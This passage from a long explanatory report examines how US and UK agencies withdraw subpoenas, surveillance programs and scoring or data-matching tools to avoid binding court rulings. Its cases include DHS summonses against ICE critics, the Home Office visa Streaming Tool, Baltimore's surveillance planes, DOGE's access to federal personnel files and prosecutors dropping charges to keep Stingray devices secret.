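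The Canadian's case would be harder for DHS to end by withdrawing its demand. Rather than only asking a court to cancel the summons, he sued the Secretary of Homeland Security on 4 May 2026 for a ruling that it exceeds section 1509 and an order against any similar demand aimed at him. The ACLU of the District of Columbia, which helps to represent him, says this goes a step further than the earlier challenges. After *Fikre*, DHS could not safely rely on a one-line email to Google to moot these claims, especially given its record with the Reddit and X users.

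His claim is also strong on the merits. The summons sought location data and activity logs from September 2025 to February 2026, which could reveal where he had been and what he had searched for. He has not entered the United States since 2015 and says he imported nothing from the country and exported nothing to it in that period. His complaint relies only on the statute, not the First Amendment, perhaps because it is unclear how far the Constitution protects a foreigner abroad. A ruling in his favor would probably not help an American whose identity prosecutors seek through a grand jury.

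The case has moved slowly. Gil (2026) summarises it in *Doe v. Mullin*, written for a law school archive whose copy of the court's docket runs to mid-November. By then the parties had argued about whether Doe could sue under a pseudonym and which papers to seal. His lawyers did not formally serve the Secretary until October. The judge had not ruled on the summons and had put off the next conference until 19 January 2027. Doe can stay anonymous from DHS only as long as Google withholds his identity, which it has not promised to do indefinitely.

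Four other users are challenging the government's move from administrative subpoenas to grand jury subpoenas. They filed a class action in Washington on 16 November 2026 over what prosecutors call "Investigation 18". The suit identifies 35 grand jury subpoenas, and the ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) says the true number is probably much higher. The ACLU, which represents the four, believes the government switched because users and companies were resisting the administrative subpoenas.

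One of the four had written "Burn ICE to the ground" on Bluesky after a shooting in New York. Another is a college student who swore at DHS, ICE and Trump on X, according to the Associated Press (AP). The student's posts, at least as the AP describes them, make it harder to believe that prosecutors use grand juries only against people who publish officers' addresses. ICE denies trying to suppress speech and says it investigates all credible threats to its staff and their families.

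Boasberg will hear the request for a preliminary injunction on 6 January 2027. In March 2026 he quashed two grand jury subpoenas to the Federal Reserve for having an improper purpose, after finding abundant evidence that prosecutors wanted to pressure its chair. The plaintiffs in Investigation 18 may have less evidence of an improper purpose, because the president did not name them in public. Prosecutors could also withdraw the four subpoenas before Boasberg certifies a class.

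David Streever, another ICE critic, has already won a court order, though it did not concern a data demand. Agents came to his home over a harsh email to the agency's acting head, and a judge barred the government from making further threats (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email*).

### How hospital patients won the rulings that social media users lack

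The closest rulings on a demand that an agency withdrew and then made again concern medical records. In 2025 the Justice Department sent administrative subpoenas to more than 20 medical institutions that provide gender-affirming care to minors, seeking patients' identities. By Just Security's count, courts blocked or quashed nine of them. One of the nine was sent to Seattle Children's Hospital, and the judge in that case thought the department's stated reason was a pretext for pressing hospitals to end the treatment.

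Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California negotiated with the department for nine months about how to anonymise its records. On 6 May 2026 the department withdrew its subpoena. The next day it served a grand jury subpoena of nearly the same scope, issued in northern Texas. Patients and their parents sued. In July Judge Patrick Pitts, who had provisionally certified a class of the hospital's patients, blocked the demand for their records. He found that the department had switched to a grand jury "to avoid another loss" and to force any challenge into a friendlier court. In New York, Judge Katherine Failla barred the department from seeking patients' information there through these or substantially similar subpoenas, whether administrative or from a grand jury. The government has appealed both orders.

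Several judges had already ruled against the administrative subpoenas for the patients' records, so Failla could describe the new ones as an attempt to recast discredited demands. The Reddit and X users had no such rulings, because DHS withdrew its demands to unmask online critics before any judge ruled on them. Users can point only to the pattern of withdrawals. This contrast is the best evidence in these cases that a missing ruling harms people who were not party to the original lawsuit.

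The Justice Department may have fought over hospital records because it had much more to lose by withdrawing than DHS did. Hospitals and patients challenged a large share of its roughly 20 subpoenas, while hardly any of the people targeted by hundreds of DHS demands sued. The department did back down in one hospital case, in Los Angeles, where it made the patients' families a useful promise: until February 2029, it must give their lawyers 28 days' notice before it asks that hospital again for records that identify patients. This is weaker than the promise in the Montco case, because the department may still make the demand. But it covers any new subpoena, and a user who knows about a grand jury subpoena in advance has a chance to fight it.

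### Twitter, the New York Times and Apple

DHS had already used section 1509 against an online critic in 2017, when its customs agency demanded that Twitter identify the person behind an account that criticised the government's immigration policy. Twitter sued in April, the agency withdrew the summons, and Twitter dropped the lawsuit the next day. DHS's inspector general still investigated, and reported in November that customs officials had issued summonses under the statute improperly.

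This inspection is the closest thing to a judgment that these summonses have received, and the inspector did not need a live dispute to carry it out. Its effect did not last, and by 2025 another branch of DHS, Homeland Security Investigations, was sending section 1509 summonses about social media users. An inspector's report does not bind that branch as a court order would, and its officials may not have known about it. Government lawyers knew by the Montco hearing, because Doe's lawyers had cited the report, but the summonses continued. Twitter had also gone to court itself in 2017, whereas companies now usually notify the user and leave them to find a lawyer.

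The Justice Department's subpoenas to the New York Times show that an agency can properly reissue a demand it has withdrawn. In July 2026 the department wanted three reporters to testify about their sources for articles on the security of President Trump's new plane. It also sought phone records, including, by mistake, those of one reporter's mother and two reporters' spouses. Federal rules treat a subpoena to a journalist as a last resort. Judge Arun Subramanian said at a public hearing that the department had done the reverse of what those rules require, and that he would have thrown out the subpoenas if it had not withdrawn them, according to *Trump administration admits legal errors and withdraws subpoenas of 3 NYT reporters* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026).

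Grynbaum and Bromwich (2026) report in *U.S. Withdraws Subpoenas Issued to New York Times Journalists* that the judge also said the department could subpoena the reporters again if it followed the procedures. The department said its investigation was continuing. A new subpoena would not be an evasion if officials had first tried to find the leak in other ways, as the rules require. The newspaper got no written ruling, but the judge gave a view in open court that other journalists can cite, though it is not binding. The Reddit user got no such statement because that case ended before any hearing.

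In early 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted iCloud backups available to the authorities, wherever the user lived. British law forbids companies from revealing such orders. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain and challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order limited to British users.

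Unlike an American administrative subpoena, an order of this kind needs a judge's approval before the government serves it. But the judge decides in private, with nobody there to argue for the users. The American government had objected on behalf of Americans, and the new order left them out. It still covered British users, who had no foreign government to object for them.

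## Withdrawn AI and data-matching systems and what followed

Five years before its second order to Apple, the Home Office withdrew software that sorted visa applications. By the end of the following year it was using another such program. Little remains of a summons once it is withdrawn, but an agency can withdraw software and keep most of it. It can revoke some passwords and restore them later, rebuild the tool under a new name, or close the program and keep the data.

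Critics therefore also argue that agencies can easily switch software off and rebuild it, that the data and any trained models can outlast the program, and that people have to challenge a system that affects thousands one person at a time. Each claim is true of some of the systems below and false of others. Most of these systems did simple scoring or matching, and one case concerns only who could access a set of databases.

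| System | What it did | When it stopped | Ruling on whether it was lawful | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Office Streaming Tool | Rated visa applications red, amber or green | August 2020 | None | Sorting by hand, then a partly automated tool |
| Los Angeles police prediction | Scored people and mapped likely crime locations | 2019 and 2020 | None | A new data-based policing scheme |
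| Chicago's Strategic Subject List | Scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting | November 2019 | None | No announced successor |
| Pasco County's offender list | Picked people for repeated police visits | 2022 to 2023 | None, but the sheriff admitted violations | A promise never to resume |
| Foreign students' records | Matched students against a crime database | April 2025 | Mostly temporary orders | Restored records and a new policy |
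| Access to federal personnel files | Opened databases to outside staff | September 2025 | Against the agency, 2026 | New access rules, with the remedy undecided |
| Baltimore's surveillance planes | Photographed most of the city every second | October 2020 | Against the city, 2021 | No more flights |

### Rebuilding a tool under another name

In 2015 the Home Office introduced its Streaming Tool, which rated immigration applications by colour. Staff gave red applications more scrutiny, and a caseworker who wanted to approve one had to justify the decision to a more senior officer. Nationality counted towards the rating, and applicants from countries on a "suspect" list were automatically rated red. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), about 99.5% of green applications succeeded, against 48.59% of red ones.

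In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, asked the High Court to find the tool unlawful. They argued that it discriminated by race and that its past results influenced its later ones. A refused visa counted as an "adverse event" against the applicant's nationality, and enough adverse events could put that nationality on the suspect list.

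For example, using invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people apply from each of two countries, one rated red and the other green, and 200 from each send forged bank statements. Staff check the red-rated country's applicants closely and catch half of the forgeries, but catch only a tenth of those from the green-rated country. They therefore refuse 100 people from the first country and 20 from the second. The first country now seems five times as risky, although its applicants were no less honest, and the figures appear to justify its red rating.

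The real gap in success rates does not prove that this happened, because a tool that accurately identified weak applications would also produce a gap. A judge might have had to decide between the two explanations, but on 3 August the Home Office wrote that it would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. It denied that the tool was discriminatory. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* reports that the charity and Foxglove had asked for an order suspending the tool until a full review of how it worked. They got the suspension but not the review, and no court decision was needed, according to Trendall (2020) in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*.

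David Neal, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, later examined what replaced the tool. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) describes staff sorting applications by hand from August 2020, without considering nationality. They checked four criteria, including whether the applicant had a steady job and whether the trip would cost no more than a tenth of their yearly income. Applications that met at least three went to a junior officer, and the rest went to a more senior one.

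In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities whose applications could get extra checks. In November it moved the sorting into a partly automated database. It also renamed the system the Complexity Application Routing Solution, because the old name had the same initials as a resettlement scheme for Afghans. By the end of 2022 the database held 42 risk profiles, 41 of which sent matching applications to senior officers as complex.

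The use of nationality, the claimants' main objection, returned within 15 months. Kapadia, writing for immigration practitioners, says the Home Office promised that replacement systems would not use nationality. But the letter, as quoted by UK Human Rights Blog, promised this only during the redesign. The Home Office could therefore bring nationality back without breaking this promise, and the claimants had no judgment to rely on.

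But the new system differed from the old one in more than name. Neal found that no profile sorted people by nationality alone, except for four nationalities the Home Office treated as low risk. Staff had written an equality assessment for every profile, and they generally decided applications on their merits. Managers said the legal challenge had made them reconsider their approach, and one called the new process "legally bulletproof". This is fairly good evidence that an agency can learn from a legal challenge even when no court rules against it.

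But the Home Office had not kept its new safeguards up to date. Of the 45 profiles inspectors counted, only 19 were still within their review date. Managers also told inspectors about a rule that classed one age group as simple cases. The published policy did not mention this rule, so applicants had no way of knowing about it or challenging it.

The feedback loop may also remain in a weaker form. The current nationality list is based partly on how often officials refuse people from each country for reasons such as deception, and officials find more deception where they check more closely. The list also uses asylum claims, which depend less on how closely staff check an application.

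The Home Office could withdraw the tool easily because it only decided who should read each application. Managers told the inspectors that the pandemic had made it a good time to stop, since few people were travelling. But even in a normal year, with about 2.5 million visit visa applications, staff might have been able to do the sorting themselves. If each application took an illustrative two minutes to sort, the job would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 50 full-time staff in a network of more than 1,400. An agency that used software to search millions of faces could not replace it with 50 clerks.

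Los Angeles also gives the rebuilding claim some support. Its police department's LASER program gave people points for things like gang membership and past arrests, and circulated bulletins about people classed as chronic offenders. The department dropped LASER in April 2019, after its inspector general found that officers had applied the criteria inconsistently. A year later it stopped using PredPol, commercial software that predicted where property crimes would happen, and its chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget. Activists had sued for records about these tools, but no court ruled on whether the tools were lawful. The department then announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, which the activists regarded as the old approach under a friendlier name.

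Chicago's police retired their Strategic Subject List in November 2019 and never announced a successor. The list at one point held scores for almost 400,000 people. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, had studied an early version and found that people on it were no less likely to be shot afterwards but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city's inspector general criticised the scores as unreliable and warned that they could harm people who had been arrested but never convicted.

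The departments in Los Angeles and Chicago withdrew their tools after bad reviews and, in one case, a budget cut. No court was about to rule on either tool, so strategic mooting is a poor explanation for the withdrawals. An agency can easily give up a tool that doesn't work, whether or not it is legal.

### The sheriff who could not withdraw in time

The case of Pasco County, Florida, is the best evidence that a lawsuit can permanently end a police prediction program. The sheriff's office began the program in 2011. A simple algorithm scored people by their records, and deputies repeatedly visited the homes of those it marked as "prolific offenders", many of them under 18. The deputies looked for reasons to cite the families, such as long grass or a missing house number. They made more than 13,000 of these visits in six years, according to court papers cited in RedState's *Florida Sheriff's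 Office Discontinuing Pre-Crime Intelligence Program After Slew of Lawsuits* (2023). One deputy wrote in an email that the goal was "to get them to move away or go to prison".

Residents sued with help from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. The sheriff's office at first defended the program. According to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024), a spokeswoman said in 2022 that it had reduced crime and that the office would not apologise. In 2023 the office told the court that it was phasing out the list. It later said it had stopped in 2022 and did not intend to start again, and argued that the request for an injunction was therefore moot.

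A magistrate judge recommended rejecting that argument. One of the residents' lawyers, quoted by RedState, a conservative news site, said that members of the sheriff's office had testified they could restart the program if they thought it necessary. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but the sheriff also still insisted that the program was constitutional. Under the voluntary cessation rule, that position does not settle whether the case is moot, but it makes a promise to stop less convincing.

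The case ended in December 2024, just before trial. According to *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an announcement by the Institute for Justice, the sheriff admitted that the visits had violated the Constitution in three ways, paid a six-figure sum and promised that the program would never resume. The federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement. The sheriff's promise covered the whole program, whereas DHS's promise in the Montco case covered only two accounts.

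The residents probably did so much better for two reasons. Local governments do not share the federal government's immunity from damages claims, so ending the program could not end the lawsuit. The residents' lawyers, the Institute for Justice, also wanted more than relief for their clients. The institute brings this kind of case repeatedly, so it had as much reason as the sheriff to care about future cases. But the settlement is not a ruling, so a sheriff in another county could still set up a similar list without disobeying any court.

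Ending the program also did not prevent a ruling over its records. The Florida branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations had sued for them in September 2022. When the sheriff's office discontinued the program, it said it would hand them over, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay. A state appeals court still ruled in May 2025 that refusing to release them had broken Florida's public records law, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which represented the group.

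### When the data outlasts the program

Baltimore's police ended their aerial surveillance program but still lost in court because they had kept some of the pictures. From May to October 2020, a private company flew planes over the city for the police, photographing about 90% of it every second. Each person appeared as a dot too small to recognise, but an analyst could follow the dot from a crime scene to a front door, then use street cameras and licence plate readers to identify the person.

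Local activists sued before the flights began. A trial judge refused to stop the program, and in November 2020 a three-judge Fourth Circuit panel upheld that decision. By then the pilot period was over. The full court agreed to rehear the case, and in February 2021 the city cancelled its contract with the company and then argued that the case was moot.

The company had deleted most of the images but still held about a seventh of them, which related to some 200 criminal cases. The activists had asked the court to stop the police from using the images as well as collecting them, so the judges could still grant part of what they had asked for. In June 2021 the court ruled against the city by eight votes to seven. It held that using the images to reconstruct people's movements was a search, and that doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

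The city could probably have strengthened its mootness argument by deleting everything. The activists would then have had to argue that the flights might resume, and the city had a good answer to that because it had publicly cancelled the contract. But deleting the images would have meant losing possible evidence in about 200 cases. Agencies often run surveillance programs in order to keep the data, so an agency that wants to moot a case may have to give up the most valuable thing its program produced, which would in itself be a considerable victory for the people under surveillance.

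Two residents sued Norfolk, Virginia, in 2024 over its network of more than 170 licence plate cameras. In February 2025 a federal judge let their case continue, partly because of the Baltimore ruling, which binds federal trial judges throughout the Fourth Circuit. Norfolk kept its cameras and kept defending the case. In January 2026 the same judge ruled for the city, finding that the cameras did not capture enough of anyone's movements to count as a search. Norfolk's decision not to withdraw fits the worked example of the 1,000 demands, in which an agency should fight when it has a good chance of winning and a lot to lose by stopping.

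Retained data has also mattered in a lawsuit about federal personnel files. In January 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources department, opened its databases to staff linked to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk. The files cover tens of millions of employees, retirees and job applicants. Sixteen people received administrative access to at least 14 systems, according to AFGE's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). AFGE, the American Federation of Government Employees, is the union that led the lawsuit. The case concerned data that could be used for large-scale matching, though it did not depend on AI. Rogelberg's *Judge* (2026), an article in Fortune, quotes Musk complaining that government databases "don't talk to each other".

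In June 2025 Judge Denise Cote found that OPM had probably broken the Privacy Act of 1974, which requires agencies to protect personal records and limits how they share them. By the end of September OPM had removed the DOGE staff's access. In November it adopted a rule that new staff must be trained, vetted and shown to need the records before they can see them. It then asked Cote to dismiss the case as moot.

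OPM's argument resembled the one that defeated Moharam, the traveller whose removal from the No Fly List ended his case. OPM's lawyers wrote in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that any future grant of access would depend on its own facts, such as who the person was and why they needed the records, and that the rush of a new administration's first days was unlikely to recur. They stated in a footnote that OPM did not concede that it had broken the law or that the Privacy Act required its new rule.

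Cote refused to dismiss the case in December 2025 because OPM could cancel its new policies once the case was over. She also thought the new procedures did not address the unions' complaint, which was that OPM had broken the law despite the procedures it already had, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* (2025). Her reasoning is useful for cases about software because an agency can nearly always write a new access rule. If that were enough to moot a case, few cases about who may see a database would survive.

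On 20 October 2026 Cote ruled that OPM had violated two provisions of the Privacy Act. She wrote that the government's lawyers "barely defend" the legality of OPM's actions and rely instead on later events. The government won on a separate claim that DOGE had exceeded its legal powers, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026).

Cote has yet to decide what OPM must do now, which depends largely on whether DOGE staff kept any copies of the data. Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026) reports that the unions want any copies deleted. OPM argued that no evidence showed anyone had extracted personal data and spread it illegally. AFGE replied that OPM's former chief information officer had testified that staff extracted personal information for DOGE at least twice. Both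 statements could be true if OPM thinks those transfers were legal.

OPM has not looked very hard at how DOGE staff used its data. It told the court that it planned no further steps to deal with the access it had already granted, and Cote had refused to let the unions investigate how the data was used. OPM's first report on who had access left out two permissions. Its own staff found the omission in September 2025 and reported it to the court, but the mistake suggests that an official's sworn statement that access has ended is only as reliable as the agency's records. At the Social Security Administration, according to AFGE, a member of the DOGE team emailed the records of at least 1,000 people to a senior DOGE adviser. That adviser supervised several of the DOGE staff working at OPM.

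In *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, published by EFF, one of the organisations representing the unions, Trujillo (2026) says OPM should "clean up the cybersecurity mess it created". If Cote orders OPM to trace any copies, the case will give plaintiffs more than the Baltimore ruling did, because the police there admitted they still had the images. If she orders nothing, OPM will have lost on the law without having to do anything more than it had already done.

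None of these cases tests whether a lawsuit can continue because an agency still has a trained model. A lawyer for the Pasco residents called the sheriff's algorithm a glorified spreadsheet, and the Baltimore case was about photographs. But a model can retain what it learned from people's data after an agency deletes the data. The US Federal Trade Commission has treated this as a problem in cases against companies. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage app, delete face recognition models that the company had built from users' pictures without proper consent. A plaintiff suing an agency could ask for the same remedy, sensibly in the first complaint, because the Baltimore activists benefited from having asked about the images before the planes stopped.

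### One student at a time

The case of foreign students offers the strongest support for the claim that people have to challenge large systems individually. ICE keeps a record of each student in the SEVIS database, and a student whose record it terminates may have to stop studying and working. In spring 2025, officials ran about 1.3 million students' names through the FBI's National Crime Information Center and got about 6,400 matches. ICE then terminated thousands of records, some because of arrests that never led to a conviction.

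Chandraprakash Hinge, an Indian doctoral student in mechanical engineering in Texas, was one of them. Police had arrested him for reckless driving in July 2024. ICE terminated his record on 4 April 2025, and the charges against him were dismissed five days later. He sued on 11 April and within a week obtained an order restoring his record.

More than 100 lawsuits followed the terminations, and dozens of judges issued temporary orders against them. On 25 April the government announced that it would restore the records while it wrote a new policy. Together, the individual lawsuits helped students who had never sued, and did so in about three weeks, much faster than anyone on the No Fly List has obtained relief. But in the new policy the government claimed broader grounds for terminating records than the students thought the regulations allowed, and it used the policy to argue that their cases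 were moot.

Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument in *Hinge v. Lyons* in March 2026. ICE had sworn that it had "no plans" to terminate Hinge's record again because of the same crime database entry. Walton contrasted this with an earlier case in which the CIA had satisfied the court by describing its new rules as mandatory. An agency could therefore fix this problem by wording its statement more firmly.

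His other reason would be harder for ICE to avoid. The government had said that additional information might lead it to terminate the record again, and argued that this would be a separate legal wrong. But Hinge had asked for an order against any future termination without a fair process, whatever the reason. As in Fikre, the breadth of the request kept the case from becoming moot. In the Alaska case, by contrast, the student had accepted an agreement that protected him only against another termination based solely on a criminal records search.

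Walton cited six other rulings that had reached the same conclusion. Two came from his own court, one of them issued just two days earlier, so three judges there had separately decided the same question within a month. After 11 months, Hinge had his record back and could continue his lawsuit, but he still had no final ruling on whether ICE had lawfully terminated it. In May 2025, a judge in California protected students nationwide, but a month later the Supreme Court sharply limited such orders.

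The other cases fit the claim less well. A charity challenged the Home Office's tool on behalf of everyone the tool affected, a few families ended the Pasco program for the whole county, and unions sued OPM for their members. Group challenges can also fail. In March 2026, unions lost a similar case about DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment system. The judge accepted that they could sue for their members but found that they had not challenged a "final agency action", as the law requires, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026).

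The most important factor seems to be whether the agency can exempt one person. ICE can restore one student's record, and the FBI can take one traveller off a list, while the rest of the system runs as before. Baltimore could not leave the activists out of photographs of the whole city. Live face recognition involves both situations. Police can quickly delete a plaintiff from a watchlist, but they cannot easily stop scanning that person's face, because the cameras would have to recognise the plaintiff to ignore them. Someone who objects to being on the list can therefore expect an offer of removal, but police will find it much harder to end a challenge to the scanning by exempting the person who brought it.

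## Surveillance cases that never reach a binding ruling

Baltimore announced its surveillance flights in advance, and the foreign students found out within days that ICE had terminated their records. Most people under surveillance get no such notice, so they never sue. When only a handful of people can sue over a practice, an agency may be able to avoid a ruling altogether by backing out of two or three cases.

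### Proving that the government is watching

In the United States, a court must normally ensure that the target of an ordinary police wiretap is told about it within 90 days after it ends. In foreign-intelligence surveillance, the government has to tell people only if it intends to use evidence from the surveillance against them, usually in a prosecution, so someone it watches but never charges may never find out.

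Congress widened this kind of surveillance in 2008 by adding section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target, including those to and from Americans. Amnesty International sued on the day the section took effect, together with lawyers and journalists who often spoke to people the government might want to watch. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held five to four that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

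Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and listed five things that would have to happen first. The government would have to target one of the plaintiffs' contacts, and do so under section 702 instead of some other power. The special court that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance would have to approve it. The interception would then have to work and pick up a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. To illustrate, even if each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be about 33%.

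That sum is for a single contact, though. A lawyer who speaks to dozens of foreign witnesses over several years runs a much higher risk. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought it very likely that the government would intercept at least some of the plaintiffs' conversations. Some plaintiffs had already paid to fly abroad and talk in person. The majority answered that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never come.

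Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a secret court order that made part of Verizon hand over records of all its customers' calls. The ACLU, whose lawyers had represented the losing side in *Clapper*, was a Verizon customer and could now prove that the NSA had its records. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, held that Congress had never authorised the program, and Congress ended it in that form the next month. The two lawsuits concerned different programs, but the ACLU got a ruling in the second mainly because an illegal leak had made that program public.

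Even plaintiffs who can prove they were surveilled may not get a ruling, because the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the privilege's modern form in 1953, when it let the Air Force withhold an accident report from the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash. The families obtained the report about half a century later. It described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret.

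The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued in 2015 over the NSA's searches of traffic on the internet's main cables. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit let the case go ahead because Wikimedia exchanged so many messages with so many countries that the NSA had plausibly copied some of them. In 2021 the same court ended the case, holding that the NSA could not defend itself without revealing state secrets. In 2022, in a case about an FBI informant in Southern California mosques, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the state secrets privilege is not displaced by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which lets judges examine surveillance evidence in private.

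An agency that can rely on the state secrets privilege has no need to withdraw a surveillance program, because it can avoid a ruling and keep the program running. Local police using face recognition would struggle to claim the privilege, so it mostly explains why courts say so little about intelligence agencies.

### Defendants who are not told

In theory, a criminal defendant is in a better position than Amnesty was, because a prosecutor has to show where the evidence came from. The majority in *Clapper* relied on this. Donald Verrilli, the government's chief advocate at the Supreme Court, had told the justices that defendants would get notice when prosecutors used section 702 evidence, and Alito wrote that those defendants could then challenge the law.

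The New York Times reported later in 2013 that the Justice Department had not been giving that notice when section 702 surveillance had only led agents to other evidence. Verrilli objected once he learned of the practice. In October 2013, five years after the law passed, the department gave its first notice, to Jamshid Muhtorov, a refugee from Uzbekistan facing terrorism charges in Colorado.

Only about ten defendants are publicly known to have received such a notice in the years that followed. The government reported about 268,000 foreign targets under section 702 for 2023 alone. Comparing these figures exaggerates the problem, since nearly all those targets live abroad and will never face an American court. A more useful figure would be the number of defendants whose prosecution began with section 702 data, which only the government could count.

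These few notices to defendants led to rulings on section 702 from the appeals courts for the Ninth, Second and Tenth Circuits. The rulings mostly favoured the government, but the Second Circuit sent back the question of whether agents may search the collected messages for a particular American's name without a warrant. In December 2024 a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the searches in that case, against Agron Hasbajrami, had required a warrant. The judge still let prosecutors keep the evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on the rules of the time. Notifying even ten people can therefore lead to binding rulings if those people face prison and have lawyers.

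Police disclose face recognition even less reliably, partly because of how they use it. An officer puts a picture from a security camera into the software, which returns a list of similar faces. The officer picks one and puts that person's photograph in a line-up, where a witness chooses it. Prosecutors then present only the witness's identification. Police commonly call the software's result a lead, not evidence, and many conclude that they need not mention it.

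*The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 study by researchers at Georgetown University's law school, examined how American police forces used face recognition. The sheriff in Pinellas County, Florida, had by then run a face recognition system for about 15 years. The county's chief public defender told the researchers that prosecutors had never given the office any information about it as evidence that might help a client. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on records from more than 1,000 investigations in which police had used the software. Officers often hid its role behind phrases such as "through investigative means". Miami police had made at least 186 arrests with its help over about four years, and the Post found that roughly one in 16 of the people arrested had been told it was used.

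When defendants have learned that facial recognition software was used in their cases, courts have differed on what prosecutors must disclose. Willie Lynch, convicted in Florida of selling $50 worth of crack cocaine, learned of the software shortly before trial. In 2018 a state appeals court refused to make prosecutors hand over the other faces it had returned, because Lynch had not shown that they would have changed the verdict. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give another defendant, Francisco Arteaga, details of the software, its error rates and the other possible matches. That ruling binds trial judges in New Jersey.

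Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after a false face recognition match. He learned of the match only because detectives let it slip while questioning him. In 2024, the city settled his lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a face recognition result alone. These terms were better than most plaintiffs get, but they apply only to Detroit, and the settlement did not decide any legal question.

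### Charges dropped to protect a tool

Prosecutors can also end a challenge by withdrawing the evidence or dropping the whole case. The best-documented examples involve cell-site simulators, often called Stingrays after one brand. The device imitates a phone mast, so nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and position. Before local police could buy one, the FBI made them sign a confidentiality agreement. The New York Civil Liberties Union sued to obtain the agreement that the sheriff of Erie County, New York, signed in 2012. In it, the sheriff's office promised that, at the FBI's request, it would "seek dismissal of the case" rather than reveal information about the equipment.

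In a Baltimore robbery case in November 2014, a detective cited a similar agreement and refused to explain how police had located a suspect's phone. Judge Barry Williams threatened to hold the detective in contempt. Prosecutors then withdrew the phone and a gun as evidence and continued the case, the Baltimore Sun reported.

Tadrae McKenzie of Tallahassee, Florida, faced at least four years in prison for robbing a small-time marijuana dealer with a BB gun. A judge ordered police to show the device to his lawyers. Prosecutors instead offered him six months' probation, and he accepted, the Washington Post reported in February 2015. That April, prosecutors in St Louis dropped more than a dozen charges against three people accused of a series of robberies, according to the St Louis Post-Dispatch. An officer was due to answer the defence's questions about the device the next day. The prosecutors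 denied that the device was the reason, the newspaper reported.

Prosecutors dropped their case against Jay Michaud in March 2017 to keep the FBI's hacking code from the defence. The FBI had taken over a hidden website called Playpen and run it for about two weeks, using the code to find visitors' real internet addresses. A federal judge in Tacoma, Washington, excluded the evidence because the government would not show Michaud's lawyers all of the code. The government appealed, then told the court that the information was classified and that disclosing it was not an option.

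The Erie County agreement is unusually direct evidence of motive because officials accepted in writing, before any prosecution began, that they might have to drop a case. The motive was to keep criminals from learning how the device worked, which is different from wanting to avoid a ruling on whether police could use it without a warrant. The effect on the law was much the same, because a court cannot rule on police conduct it never learns about.

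The secrecy did not last. USA Today identified more than 800 criminal cases in which Baltimore's police had used the device, and prosecutors were always likely to fight at least one. In 2016, in the case of Kerron Andrews, who was accused of attempted murder, a Maryland appeals court held that police had needed a warrant. Playpen also led to hundreds of prosecutions. Prosecutors dropped one, but several federal appeals courts still ruled on the FBI's warrant in others. They mostly found it defective but let prosecutors keep the evidence. When police use a tool hundreds of times against people who then face prison, prosecutors can protect it for a few years but probably not permanently. Critics should worry most about cases in which the tool never leads to a charge.

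### The appeal dropped on the day its brief was due

When the government loses before a district judge, it can keep the question from reaching the appeals court by not appealing, because the winner normally cannot appeal.

This happened in November 2026 with "tower dumps", in which phone companies give investigators data on every phone that connected to a given mast during a set period. In February 2025, federal investigators looking into gang violence around Jackson, Mississippi, asked for warrants covering nine crime scenes and four phone companies. A magistrate judge refused. According to Law&Crime's *'Unfettered access into individuals' lives'*, the investigators submitted narrower requests in June about a homicide, a vehicle theft and two shootings over two days. They now wanted to identify only phones that had been near at least two of the scenes.

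The magistrate refused again. According to the ruling quoted in Court Watch's *DOJ Denied Yet Again*, the government would first have to collect and search the data of everyone else who had been nearby to find the phones that appeared twice. The government asked District Judge Carlton Reeves to overrule the magistrate, noting that its affidavits listed seven suspects. The magistrate had already found that the government lacked probable cause against any one of them for any particular crime, let alone against the bystanders, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

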